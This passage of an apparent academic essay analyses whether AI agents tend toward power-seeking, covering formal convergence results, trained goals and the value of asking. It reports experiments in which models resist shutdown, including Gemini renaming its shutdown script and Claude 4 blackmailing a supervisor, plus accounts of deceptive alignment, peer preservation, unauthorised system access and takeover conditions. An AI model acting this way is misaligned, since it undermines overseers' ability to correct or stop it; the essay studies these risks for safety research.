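Nearly all random agents will choose the veto if nearly all are easy to please, like the first agent, and the budget if nearly all are hard to please, like the second. Tarsney's three conditions allow either population, because an agent that meets them may like most outcomes or only a few. Any ranking of the veto and the budget will be wrong about one of these populations. The average described above ranks the veto (0.69) above the budget (0.65), so it is wrong about the hard-to-please agents.

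An agent that values most outcomes about equally, with a few exceptions, will mainly want control over those few. An agent that finds half of all outcomes good and half bad will instead want to ensure a good one, without caring much which. Tarsney concludes that any definition of power that ignores where an agent's goals come from will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

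This supports the objection about hardware and trust. The two ranked as equal under permuted inclusion only because their chances of success mirrored each other exactly. Most real assets don't mirror each other this way, so comparing them would require knowing something about the goal.

### How often real options nest

Tarsney's strongest results apply only when one set of lotteries contains another, and he says this will "rarely if ever" be true of a real agent's options, because most choices involve trade-offs. He still thinks the results are useful as approximations. Good's theorem, for instance, is informative even though it assumes that information is free, which it almost never is.

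Interiority is particularly hard to satisfy. It fails whenever the weaker position lets the agent rule out some outcome, because no amount of extra power can reduce that outcome's probability below zero. Even complete control over what the town builds would not count as more power than the veto in this sense, because an agent that dislikes only the park can already use the veto to prevent it.

Power is harder to rank without knowing the goal in the grand worlds that Gallow prefers, where the description of an outcome includes how the agent got there. A hospital the agent secured by giving advice is therefore a different outcome from one it secured by taking over the planning office. The two positions then share no lotteries, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold. Permuted inclusion still can, but it guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful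 position as the other one.

Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about agents that care about their own actions. No goal would be absolutely convergent for them, because an agent might dislike seeking power enough to refuse to do it in any situation. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it, so the weaker tendencies might still hold. He adds that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He most wants to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when success is doubtful and failure would leave it much worse off. Estimating that would require well-supported assumptions about its goals and what it would risk.

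In practice, an agent may not care about every small difference between outcomes. In Tarsney's model, a small change in the available lotteries changes their value to an agent only slightly, so his results hold approximately when the agent gives up little that matters to it. A machine that receives a faster processor unconditionally can still do almost everything it could do before, but if it seizes a computing centre, it loses the owners' cooperation and perhaps any chance that people will trust it again.

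The results therefore apply better to power that people give a machine than to power it takes from them. Arguments about catastrophe mostly concern the second kind, where the machine's options are least likely to nest.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney thinks his results predict more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected utility maximiser, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, and it can bring about whichever outcome it likes with a probability of 98 per cent. That position is worth at least 0.98, so the agent would prefer it to any position worth less than 0.98. We could predict this without knowing whether the agent wants the hospital, the school or the park.

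Someone can have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would defer to anyone's suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves it to future work to show when seeking power means disempowering others.

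An agent usually has to try for absolute power without being sure of getting it. Suppose the town's adviser can run for mayor. If it wins, it decides what the town builds, and if it loses, its opponent builds a park. When the chance of losing is 20 per cent, the chance of a park is at least 20 per cent if the agent runs. As an adviser, it could never get that chance below 25 per cent. Running therefore gives it every lottery over what gets built that it had as an adviser, and more, so even an agent that hates parks will run. If the chance of losing were 30 per cent, an agent that cared only about avoiding the park would remain an adviser.

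Now suppose that if the agent loses, the town dismisses it and builds nothing, which would never happen if it remained an adviser. Even if the risk of losing is tiny, running no longer gives the agent every lottery it had as an adviser. An agent that is content with any building but dreads an empty site may not run even with a 99 per cent chance of winning. A machine's attempt to take over would probably be closer to this case, since failure could lead to a shutdown that the machine might have avoided by cooperating.

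Tarsney accepts that even near-absolute power won't tempt an agent whose prospects are already very good, or one that would lose a lot by seeking it. He also thinks convergence may predict little about machines in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

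Carlsmith makes a similar distinction. If an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways, it would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a method it didn't object to. Even a slight preference for having taken over, compared with its best alternative, would then be enough reason to try. If a takeover would be difficult, we can't predict whether the AI would try without looking at its options and motives in detail.

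He finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent AI would have such an advantage if progress were extremely fast. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new system. That protection would depend on those AIs continuing to work for people. If they joined forces with the new system, or each began to pursue its own ends, humanity could lose control even though no single AI could have taken over alone.

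## Which goals agents are likely to have

Whether an AI would attempt a difficult takeover depends partly on what it wants. The two sides of the convergence debate disagree more about which goals an AI is likely to have than about the mathematics. Gallow and Turner assume no knowledge of an agent's goals and treat every outcome alike. Other writers count only the goals that fit the way an agent behaved in training, and others expect a machine that has learned from human writing to have goals much like ours.

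Suppose a robot learns to tidy a warehouse, and its owners then move it to an unfamiliar building and ask it to switch itself off. It could instead stay on and settle in a workshop, a greenhouse or a library. If we know nothing about which of these four outcomes it would prefer, the earlier count applies. One of the rooms has the highest reward in 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four rewards, so the robot has a 75 per cent chance of staying on.

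Using what we know about an agent should improve predictions of whether it will seek power, but those predictions then apply to a narrower range of goals. Tarsney points out that results assuming a lot about an agent's goals give only limited support to convergence in Bostrom's sense, because Bostrom's claim covers a wide range of goals. Most machines that people build could turn out to seek power even if most possible goals don't favour it, and the reverse is also possible.

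### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out many goals. A robot trained for months to put boxes on shelves probably doesn't have the goal of putting them on the floor. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether agents would still tend to avoid shutdown if we counted only the goals that training doesn't rule out.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" defines the training-compatible goal set as every reward function for which the trained agent's actions were the best ones in the situations it met during training. Its example is CoinRun, a video game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went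 to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though the feedback in training was correct.

Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or do something else. Their proof applies Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable decision rules. For the robot, it works like this:

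1. The robot never saw the new building in training, so the rewards that its goal gives to the three rooms and to being off made no difference to its behaviour there. If we swap any two of these rewards, the new goal fits the training just as well.
2. The robot collects the reward for being off only once, but it collects a room's reward at every step it spends there. Suppose each step counts for three-quarters as much as the one before. Staying in a room forever is then worth four times the room's reward, because 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4.
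3. Take a goal that gives 10 for being off, 2 for the greenhouse, 1 for the workshop and 0 for the library. The greenhouse is worth 8 in total, so the robot switches itself off.
4. Swap the rewards for being off and for the greenhouse. The greenhouse is now worth 40 and being off is worth 2, so the robot stays on. Swapping with the workshop or the library also makes it stay on.
5. Every goal that favours switching off therefore has three partners that favour staying on, and no two goals share a partner.

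At least three-quarters of the training-compatible goals therefore favour staying on. If the robot is patient enough and has *n* places it can keep returning to, the share is at least n/(n + 1), or about 91 per cent for ten places.

For three rooms, this is the same 75 per cent that we got from ignorance, because of two assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar make. They assume that the robot can't get back from the new building to anywhere it saw in training, so training has no bearing on the rewards that matter to its choice. They also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Together, these assumptions mean that we know no more about those rewards than we did before considering training.

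The assumption of a random pick is hard to accept. In unfamiliar levels, the agent in CoinRun kept heading for the end, which the new levels shared with the old ones, rather than giving those levels arbitrary values. A robot that had learned to value tidy shelves would presumably look for shelves in the new building. If we swap two rewards there, its goal becomes something like "tidy shelves, except in this building, where only standing in the greenhouse matters". That goal fits the training perfectly, but few people would expect training to produce it.

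The proof also requires that no reward is negative. Suppose the robot loses 2 for being off and 3 for every step it spends in any of the rooms, so it switches itself off. If we swap the rewards for being off and for the greenhouse, it still switches itself off, because staying in the greenhouse would lose it 8 in total, while being off would lose it only 3. Designers often attach a small penalty to every step so that a machine finishes quickly. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and hope that others will relax them. Their list also includes a finite environment, a patient agent, and that the agent learns a goal at all.

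Training might also favour dangerous goals instead of selecting goals at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system with a broad, misaligned goal that behaves well because it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high reward it earns strengthens the misaligned goal. Once the system detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly. If this is right, assuming a random pick from the compatible set would underestimate the danger. But the process can only strengthen a misaligned goal that the system already has. The paper argues separately that very capable systems are likely to develop one.

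### Goals learned from people

The agent in CoinRun could learn what to pursue only from its rewards. A language model was trained on a great deal of text about games and coins, and a person can tell it what to do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that this makes a loss of control much less likely. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to do its reasoning. People give it goals in ordinary language, and it stores them in a form people can read. It behaves roughly as everyday psychology would predict for someone with those goals and beliefs.

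Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents help with three problems: reward misspecification, where designers reward something that differs from what they want; goal misgeneralisation; and the difficulty of working out what a system is trying to do. A designer can tell a language agent to "get the coin, wherever it is" and then read the agent's plan.

Thorstad makes a similar argument, using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In Russell's example, a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living person, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. Simple systems do make mistakes like this. One agent, rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But when Thorstad gave Russell's goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone,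 it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad also expects misgeneralisation to become rarer and milder as training gets broader. One simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys and ignored the chests. He points out that any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. He adds that no known case comes close to the kind of misgeneralisation that would lead a machine to disempower humanity.

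GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood the unstated conditions of a request to cure cancer. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do partway through a long task, when the harmful step may be less obvious and nobody asks about it first. Likewise, being able to read an agent's goals is reassuring only if the language model acts on them as people would expect, and training also gives the model tendencies of its own.

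If machines end up with human-like goals, we should expect most of them to want moderate amounts of power and to have scruples about how they get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an existential catastrophe would prevent many final goals from being achieved, so an agent with such goals would have a reason to accept shutdown if its own actions were about to cause such a catastrophe.

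But people also want to stay alive for its own sake, and some want power for its own sake. A machine that learned these desires from us might resist shutdown without any instrumental reasoning. Its moral concerns could also make it disobedient. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which AI models acted to protect other models. The researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, possibly based on patterns in human data. If so, the kind of moral concern Thorstad finds reassuring can also lead a machine to obstruct the people in charge of it.

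Carlsmith considers the objection that people seek power because evolution selected for it, which won't be true of machines. He replies that the convergence argument relies on the usefulness of power, not on a comparison with people, and that some training methods resemble evolution anyway. He thinks a stronger objection is that training a machine not to seek power in unintended ways may not be very hard, since people would be trying to do this and evolution wasn't. He still expects machines that plan in pursuit of problematic objectives to have some incentive to seek power by default.

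### Tasks that end, and goals that don't

Most instructions that people give machines describe tasks with an end, such as translating a contract or booking a flight. Such tasks limit what an agent can gain from power. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it succeeds, and already has a 98 per cent chance of success. More power can raise that chance by at most 2 percentage points. If trying to get power carries a 5 per cent chance that someone shuts the agent down, its chance of success falls to 95 per cent at best, so it does better to carry out the task without seeking more power.

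Short tasks also leave little time for an investment to pay off. Suppose an agent needs *T* hours to acquire a data centre, which then makes it *s* times as fast. A task that would otherwise take *w* hours finishes sooner only if:

T + w/s < w

If acquiring the data centre takes 20 hours and makes the agent ten times as fast, it delays any task shorter than about 22 hours. It cuts the total time for a 200-hour task to 40 hours.

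A deadline usually weakens the case for gathering resources, since resources that arrive too late are useless. But it can strengthen that case when the task is too big for the agent's current resources. If the 200-hour task is due in 48 hours, the agent can meet the deadline only by acquiring the data centre.

A small open-ended component can make a bounded goal dangerous again. Suppose the agent with a 98 per cent chance of success also values each theorem it proves at 0.001, with no upper limit. If it does its job normally, it will have time to prove ten theorems, worth 0.01, for a total expected value of 0.99. If it took over many computers, it could finish the job and prove a million theorems, worth 1,000. Even if a takeover had only a 1 per cent chance of success and failure was worth nothing, attempting it would have an expected value of about 10.

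In normal use, theorems account for about 1 per cent of what this agent can expect to gain, so it would behave almost exactly like an agent that cared only about its job. Tests under normal conditions would probably not reveal the difference. The danger depends on how much weight the agent gives the open-ended part of its goals, multiplied by how much more of that part it could achieve by gaining power.

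An upper limit on the combined value of all the theorems removes most of the danger. With a limit of 0.02, a takeover would need about a 97 per cent chance of success to be worth attempting. A dislike of effort is a less reliable safeguard, because an agent that dislikes only its own effort could build a copy of itself without that dislike to do the work.

In Krakovna and Kramar's model, every positive reward is similarly open-ended, because it keeps adding up for as long as the robot stays on. Their result therefore applies better to a machine with a lasting goal than to one that is translating a contract.

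### Why some models resist shutdown

In experiments, language models have shown some of the behaviour that the convergence claim predicts. In the most comprehensive test that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the models called up one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

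The maths was an assigned goal, and nothing suggests that the models valued it otherwise. Thorstad finds the result unsurprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and shutdown would interrupt it. When they also told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when they added that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the task. It fell to 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

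The researchers had used the same test in earlier work at Palisade Research. A team at Google DeepMind built its own version to find out why models resist. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved as follows over 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown comes without advance warning | 7% |
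| Instructions say that shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team counted anything other than immediately using the command as a failure to comply, including attempts to save results or submit answers early, so the 7 per cent figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in all the other runs. But even after an advance warning, Gemini sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run.

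The team concluded that Gemini resisted shutdown because its instructions conflicted and it was unclear which took priority. In a third of the runs where it didn't comply at once, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This rose to 89 per cent among the smaller number of failures after an advance warning. One investigator compared Gemini's situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is how to get round this.

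The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and on a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, neither of which resisted in 500 runs. This is strong evidence against a powerful desire to survive, especially as Gemini complied even when it expected to be wiped. It doesn't rule out a weak desire, because with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate of resistance could be as high as about 0.3 per cent. The team also didn't test Grok 4, the model that had resisted most persistently, and it doesn't claim that its instructions would work in other settings.

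The last row of the table is what we would expect of a task that ends. Once Gemini has submitted its answers, shutting down can no longer stop it from completing the task.

Ambiguous instructions and instrumental convergence can both help explain the models' behavior. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the models did exactly what the convergence claim predicts. On this view, they tried to stay on because that was useful for the task, unless a clear enough instruction outweighed this. One of the investigators agreed that this was "narrow" convergence, in which a model works out that shutdown would stop its current task. He saw no evidence in these tests of a "general" tendency for models to preserve themselves, which they would learn in training and carry across situations.

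The commenter thought the distinction mattered little, because a model that works out afresh in every conversation that staying on is useful will resist shutdown as regularly as one with a lasting desire to survive. The investigator replied that if people can set a model's goal in each conversation, they can also set limits that take priority over it. Such a limit worked for shutdown, but only after someone had noticed the problem and written an instruction about it. The commenter doubted that people could do this for every harmful step that might be useful, and expected such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

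In another well-known experiment, the model may have been doing more than pursuing an assigned task. Thorstad describes how Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4, a model made by Anthropic, access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Another commenter on Google DeepMind's post noted that, in this research, models seemed to resist even when nobody had given them a specific goal. If so, the resistance must come partly from something they learned in training, which could be a desire to survive or a habit of continuing a story in the way its details suggest.

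Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer from the maths tests that future machines would resist shutdown when their actions would be catastrophic. No one stood to be harmed in these tests, they all involved a single task, and most of the resistance that occurred despite an instruction to allow shutdown came from one model. These are good reasons for caution about predicting catastrophe, but they count less against the modest claim that a capable model with an unfinished task will sometimes treat shutdown as an obstacle.

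### How far a prompt can change the tendency

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested how easily instructions can strengthen or weaken this kind of behaviour. He used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) designed to tempt models into things like evading shutdown, copying themselves or deceiving people. Each prompt was given one of two short endings. One encouraged the model to put its objective first and preserve its ability to act, and the other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. Another model then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed the kind of strategy the convergence claim predicts.

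The models were versions of Qwen3, an openly available language model, with 4 billion or 30 billion parameters. The "base" versions have learned only to continue text, the "instruct" versions have had further training to follow instructions, and the "thinking" versions have had training in longer reasoning. The table shows how often each gave a response of the convergent kind:

| Version of Qwen3 | Ending that encourages it | Ending that forbids it |
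|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, base | 66% | 24% |
| 4 billion, instruct | 72% | 4% |
| 4 billion, thinking | 82% | 10% |
| 30 billion, base | 60% | 25% |
| 30 billion, instruct | 82% | 3% |
| 30 billion, thinking | 73% | 4% |

The larger instruct model did better than the smaller one by a single response when the ending forbade such behaviour. Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into gaps of a few percentage points. The large differences between the two endings are much more reliable. They show that a sentence or two can produce or suppress these responses in a model that follows instructions.

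If a short instruction can change a model's behaviour as much as it did in this experiment, the goals of machines in use depend on their users as well as their designers. Hoscilowicz points out that this flexibility helps people who want a dangerous model as well as those who want a safe one, especially when anyone can download the model and retrain it. The experiment doesn't show how the models behave by default, because every prompt had one of the two endings. Nor does it show that the models had learned a goal that favours power, since the encouraging ending is nearly a request for power-seeking strategies.

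### Unauthorised access for a narrow task

The convergence claim also predicts that agents will gain access to systems and take resources without permission. For example, if a developer gives a group of AI agents a cybersecurity test, the agents might break into another company's systems to find out how the test is scored.

A case like this would support part of the convergence claim, because agents with a narrow assigned task would have found it useful to enter systems without authorisation. It would also weaken the hope that understanding human instructions and moral limits will keep language agents within bounds, since whatever these agents understood about authorisation would not have stopped them.

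These agents want access only to learn something specific, so their behavior would be much weaker evidence that agents accumulate power. An agent gathering power for general use would also want to keep its access afterwards, or to take whatever might be useful for other purposes. Convergence is a claim about what different goals have in common, so many agents working on the same test would provide little more evidence for it than a single agent would.

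The experiments on language models don't reveal much about long-run goals either. The maths tests ended after a few problems, and in Hoscilowicz's experiment each model wrote one response per scenario. A model that resists shutdown to finish a quiz may have no plans beyond the quiz. Compliance is also hard to interpret, because a model with a long-run goal might comply if it recognised that it was being tested, and Gemini often suspected that it was.

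A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested a more informative experiment, which was to train a goal into a model instead of writing it in the instructions, and then see whether the model resisted shutdown for the sake of that goal. One of the investigators expected stronger resistance in that case.

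## What the objections imply for the value of asking

Most of the objections to convergence concern agents whose goals are already settled. An agent that is unsure of its goal must also choose whether to find out more before it acts. Its expected gain from asking depends on how likely its value hypotheses are to conflict about power, and on how much is at stake when they do.

### What a reliable answer is worth

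Suppose an agent can either acquire some power or refrain, and a person who knows which value hypothesis is right will tell the agent if asked, with no downside to asking. Let *d* be the gain from acquiring rather than refraining under a given hypothesis, so *d* is positive if acquiring is better and negative if refraining is better. E[ ] is the average over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

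1. If the agent chooses without asking, it acquires when the average of *d* is positive and refrains when it is negative. It expects to gain E[d] or 0, whichever is larger.
2. If it asks first, it acquires only when *d* is positive. It then expects to gain E[max(d, 0)], which counts each gain in full and each loss as zero.
3. The value of asking is the difference between these two amounts. If the agent would otherwise have acquired, the answer helps only by sparing it losses, which are worth E[max(−d, 0)] on average. If it would otherwise have refrained, the answer helps only by revealing gains, which are worth E[max(d, 0)].
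4. The agent acquires by default when the expected gains outweigh the expected losses, and refrains when they don't. In both cases the answer is worth the smaller of the two:

Value of asking = min(E[max(d, 0)], E[max(−d, 0)])

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the same formula for a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, a person lets it go ahead when the plan is good for her and switches it off when it isn't, so the robot learns from her decision whether the plan's value to her is positive or negative. The robot gains by waiting if it gives some probability to both. The calculations below extend the paper's formula from off switches to acquiring power.

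Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that an agent with no way of learning more about its reward function can ignore its uncertainty and behave exactly as it would if its goal were the average of the candidate reward functions. An uncertain agent that can't ask therefore behaves just like one that is certain of a compromise goal.

Decision analysts call the value of a complete and reliable answer the expected value of perfect information. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) notes that this is the most a risk-neutral decision maker would pay for the answer. According to *Value of Information* (2017), it is also an upper limit on the expected gain from any new information. It therefore limits what any real adviser's answer could be worth.

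### Good's theorem on free information

The formula covers a choice between two acts, but a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good covers any number of acts and any kind of free evidence. Good proved that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. He published the theorem in a note that some authors date to 1966 and others to 1967.

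Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let f(j, k) be the expected utility of act *j* if the evidence turns out to be *k*, multiplied by the probability of *k*. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each *k* and then add up the results. An agent that doesn't look must pick one act and add up its results over every *k*. The first total can't be smaller than the second:

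Sum over k of [max over j of f(j, k)] ≥ max over j of [sum over k of f(j, k)]

An agent that asks can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. It expects to gain by asking unless the same act would be best whatever the answer. If acquiring power is the best act under every value hypothesis, the value of asking is zero.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's puzzle about why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell shows that Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had given a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s but never published it.

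The philosopher Skyrms spells out several of the theorem's conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that looking must not change the situation. Costello violates this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The agent must also expect to draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then choose the best act. A machine that expected someone to tamper with its reasoning as soon as it asked would not meet this condition.

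Skyrms shows that the theorem fails for evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. Gallow gives an example in which Sia wants only paperclips. A predictor that is never wrong has already given her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would hand one back today, and nothing otherwise. If she hears the prediction, she won't hand one back whatever it was, so the predictor will have given her nothing. If she doesn't hear it, she will hand one back, because doing so is a sign that she has the hundred. If she plans ahead, she will give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction, since this leaves her with 9 instead of none. But the example depends on someone having acted on a forecast of what Sia would do once she knew, and most questions about values don't involve such a forecast.

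Another exception may matter more for an agent that doubts its goals. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible theories of how such agents should decide. An agent that couldn't assign definite probabilities to its value hypotheses might be one of them. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem may be false. They propose instead that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only as a way of doing so. This agrees with the formula when no answer would change whether the agent acquires power.

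### Two ways of having nothing to ask

Suppose an agent has five equally likely value hypotheses, under which acquiring a computing centre would gain it 10, 6, 4, 2 and 1. The table shows what happens if acquiring the centre also has a cost, which is the same under every hypothesis:

| Cost | Gains after the cost | Choice without asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 6, 4, 2, 1 | Acquire | 0 |
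| 3 | 7, 3, 1, −1, −2 | Acquire | 0.6 |
| 4.6 | 5.4, 1.4, −0.6, −2.6, −3.6 | Either | 1.36 |
| 5 | 5, 1, −1, −3, −4 | Refrain | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2, −2, −4, −6, −7 | Refrain | 0.4 |
| 12 | −2, −6, −8, −10, −11 | Refrain | 0 |

At a cost of 5, the positive numbers add up to 6 and the negative ones to −8. Dividing by five gives expected gains of 1.2 and expected losses of 1.6, so the agent would not acquire the centre if it had to choose at once. Two of the five possible answers would lead it to acquire the centre, which makes asking worth the expected gains of 1.2.

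Asking is most valuable when the cost of acquiring power is 4.6, the average of the five original gains. The value of asking equals the smaller of the expected gains and the expected losses. A higher cost reduces the expected gains and increases the expected losses, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. At that cost, the agent has no preference between acquiring power and refraining until it hears the answer.

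With a penalty of 12 for taking the centre, asking is worthless again, but now the agent leaves the centre alone. An agent that doesn't ask therefore won't necessarily seize power. The drawbacks that Gallow, Thorstad and Sharadin describe can give an agent a reason to ask, but that reason disappears if they are large enough under every hypothesis. For example, an agent might be unsure whether its purpose was medicine or mathematics but certain that it shouldn't rob anyone, so it wouldn't need to ask before deciding against a robbery.

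Making an agent less sure of its goals doesn't always make asking more valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot whose beliefs follow a normal distribution has more reason to wait the more uncertain it is. But a normal distribution always gives some probability to both gains and losses. If we multiply the five original gains by ten, the agent is far less sure how much the centre is worth, yet asking is still worth nothing. For asking to have value, the agent's doubts must include at least one hypothesis on which refraining is better. Adding doubts for this purpose also has a drawback, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces less value when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants.

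### Symmetrical doubts

If an agent had the same probabilities about its own goal that Gallow has about Sia's, then by his Proposition 3, either of any two acts would be equally likely to be the better one. Gallow doesn't discuss asking, but we can calculate its value from the formula.

We can infer little about the value of asking from even odds alone. An agent that is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 200 by acquiring power would refrain if it couldn't ask. Asking is worth only 0.5 to it, because half the time the answer would let it gain 1. The proof of Proposition 3 establishes the stronger result that a gain of any given size is exactly as likely as a loss of that size, so expected gains and expected losses are equal.

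Symmetrical doubts make asking as valuable as it can be for a given average stake, meaning the average size of *d* regardless of its sign. Asking is worth the smaller of the expected gains and the expected losses. The two add up to the average stake, so the smaller can't be more than half of it, and with symmetrical doubts it is exactly half. The agent that might lose 200 has an average stake of 100.5. With symmetrical doubts and the same average stake, asking would be worth 50.25 to it instead of 0.5.

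If *d* follows a normal distribution, we can calculate the value of asking from a formula that medical researchers use to decide whether a treatment needs further study. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2022), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in Two-Dimensions*, give the average of max(Y, 0) for a normal variable Y with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

E[max(Y, 0)] = μ[1 − Φ(−μ/σ)] + σφ(−μ/σ)

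Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. When the mean is zero, the first term disappears and φ(0) is 0.399, so asking is worth about 0.4 standard deviations. When the mean is positive, we subtract it from the result, because the agent would have expected to gain that much without asking. The value falls quickly as the hypotheses come to favour one side:

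| Average gain from acquiring (in standard deviations) | Chance that acquiring is better | Value of asking (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.083 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.0085 |

Still, an answer can be worth having even when one option is the clear favourite. Lee and colleagues analyse a trial of three inhaler treatments for lung disease. The simplest treatment came out best in 80 per cent of their simulated repetitions, but resolving the remaining uncertainty would have been worth about 1,000 Canadian dollars per patient.

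Under Gallow's assumptions, the value of asking also depends on the acts themselves. Suppose the scores of all worlds are independent and normal, with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ. If acquiring and refraining each lead to one world for certain, *d* has a standard deviation of 1.41σ and asking is worth 0.56σ. If each could lead to any of 100 equally likely worlds, asking is worth only 0.056σ, because under almost every hypothesis the good and bad worlds roughly cancel out for both acts, so it matters less which one the agent chooses. Having more acts to choose from raises the value of asking. With ten acts that each lead to one world for certain, it is worth 1.54σ.

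### Power that gives up nothing

By contrast, asking before acquiring power is worthless under Tarsney's inclusion, where a more powerful position offers every lottery that a weaker one does and at least one more. Moving to the more powerful position can't be a loss under any hypothesis, so *d* is never negative and the expected losses are zero. Under interiority, where the options expand in every direction, *d* is positive for every hypothesis that doesn't value all outcomes equally, so the expected losses are again zero.

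It follows from Tarsney's results, though he doesn't draw this conclusion, that his comparison also holds for an agent that is uncertain about its values. He assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change, whereas an uncertain agent expects to revise its view of what matters. But the comparison depends only on which lotteries are available. Whatever the agent comes to value after hearing an answer, the larger set of lotteries still contains the best one in the smaller set.

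Because Tarsney counts free information as power, convergence gives an agent a reason to ask at some point, but no reason to ask *first*. Suppose the agent that can either advise a town on what to build or run its planning office considers a hospital, a school and a park equally likely to be the one thing that matters. If it never finds out which, it has a one in three chance of getting the right building in either job. Finding out raises that chance to 50 per cent as an adviser, a gain of 17 percentage points, and to 80 per cent in the planning office, a gain of 47. Power makes the answer more valuable, but the agent can take the office first and ask afterwards. If it could ask only beforehand, it would ask and then take the office whatever the answer.

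Real options rarely nest exactly, but the formula still gives a limit when they nearly do. If acquiring power would leave the agent no more than 0.01 worse off under any hypothesis, neither the expected losses nor the value of asking can exceed 0.01. Like Tarsney's results, this limit is more informative about power that people give a machine than about power it takes from them.

### When most hypotheses favour power

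Even if staying on is best under most permutations of the rewards, shutdown is best under some. Suppose a robot can shut down or go to one of three rooms, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in an unknown order. It treats all 24 orders as equally likely hypotheses about its own goal, and will find out which room is best if it stays on. Compared with shutting down, staying on loses 1 if shutdown has a reward of 4, and gains 1, 2 or 3 if shutdown has a reward of 3, 2 or 1. Each case has a probability of a quarter, so the expected loss is 0.25 and the expected gain is 1.5. The robot would therefore stay on if it couldn't ask, and asking is worth 0.25 because it lets the robot avoid that expected loss.

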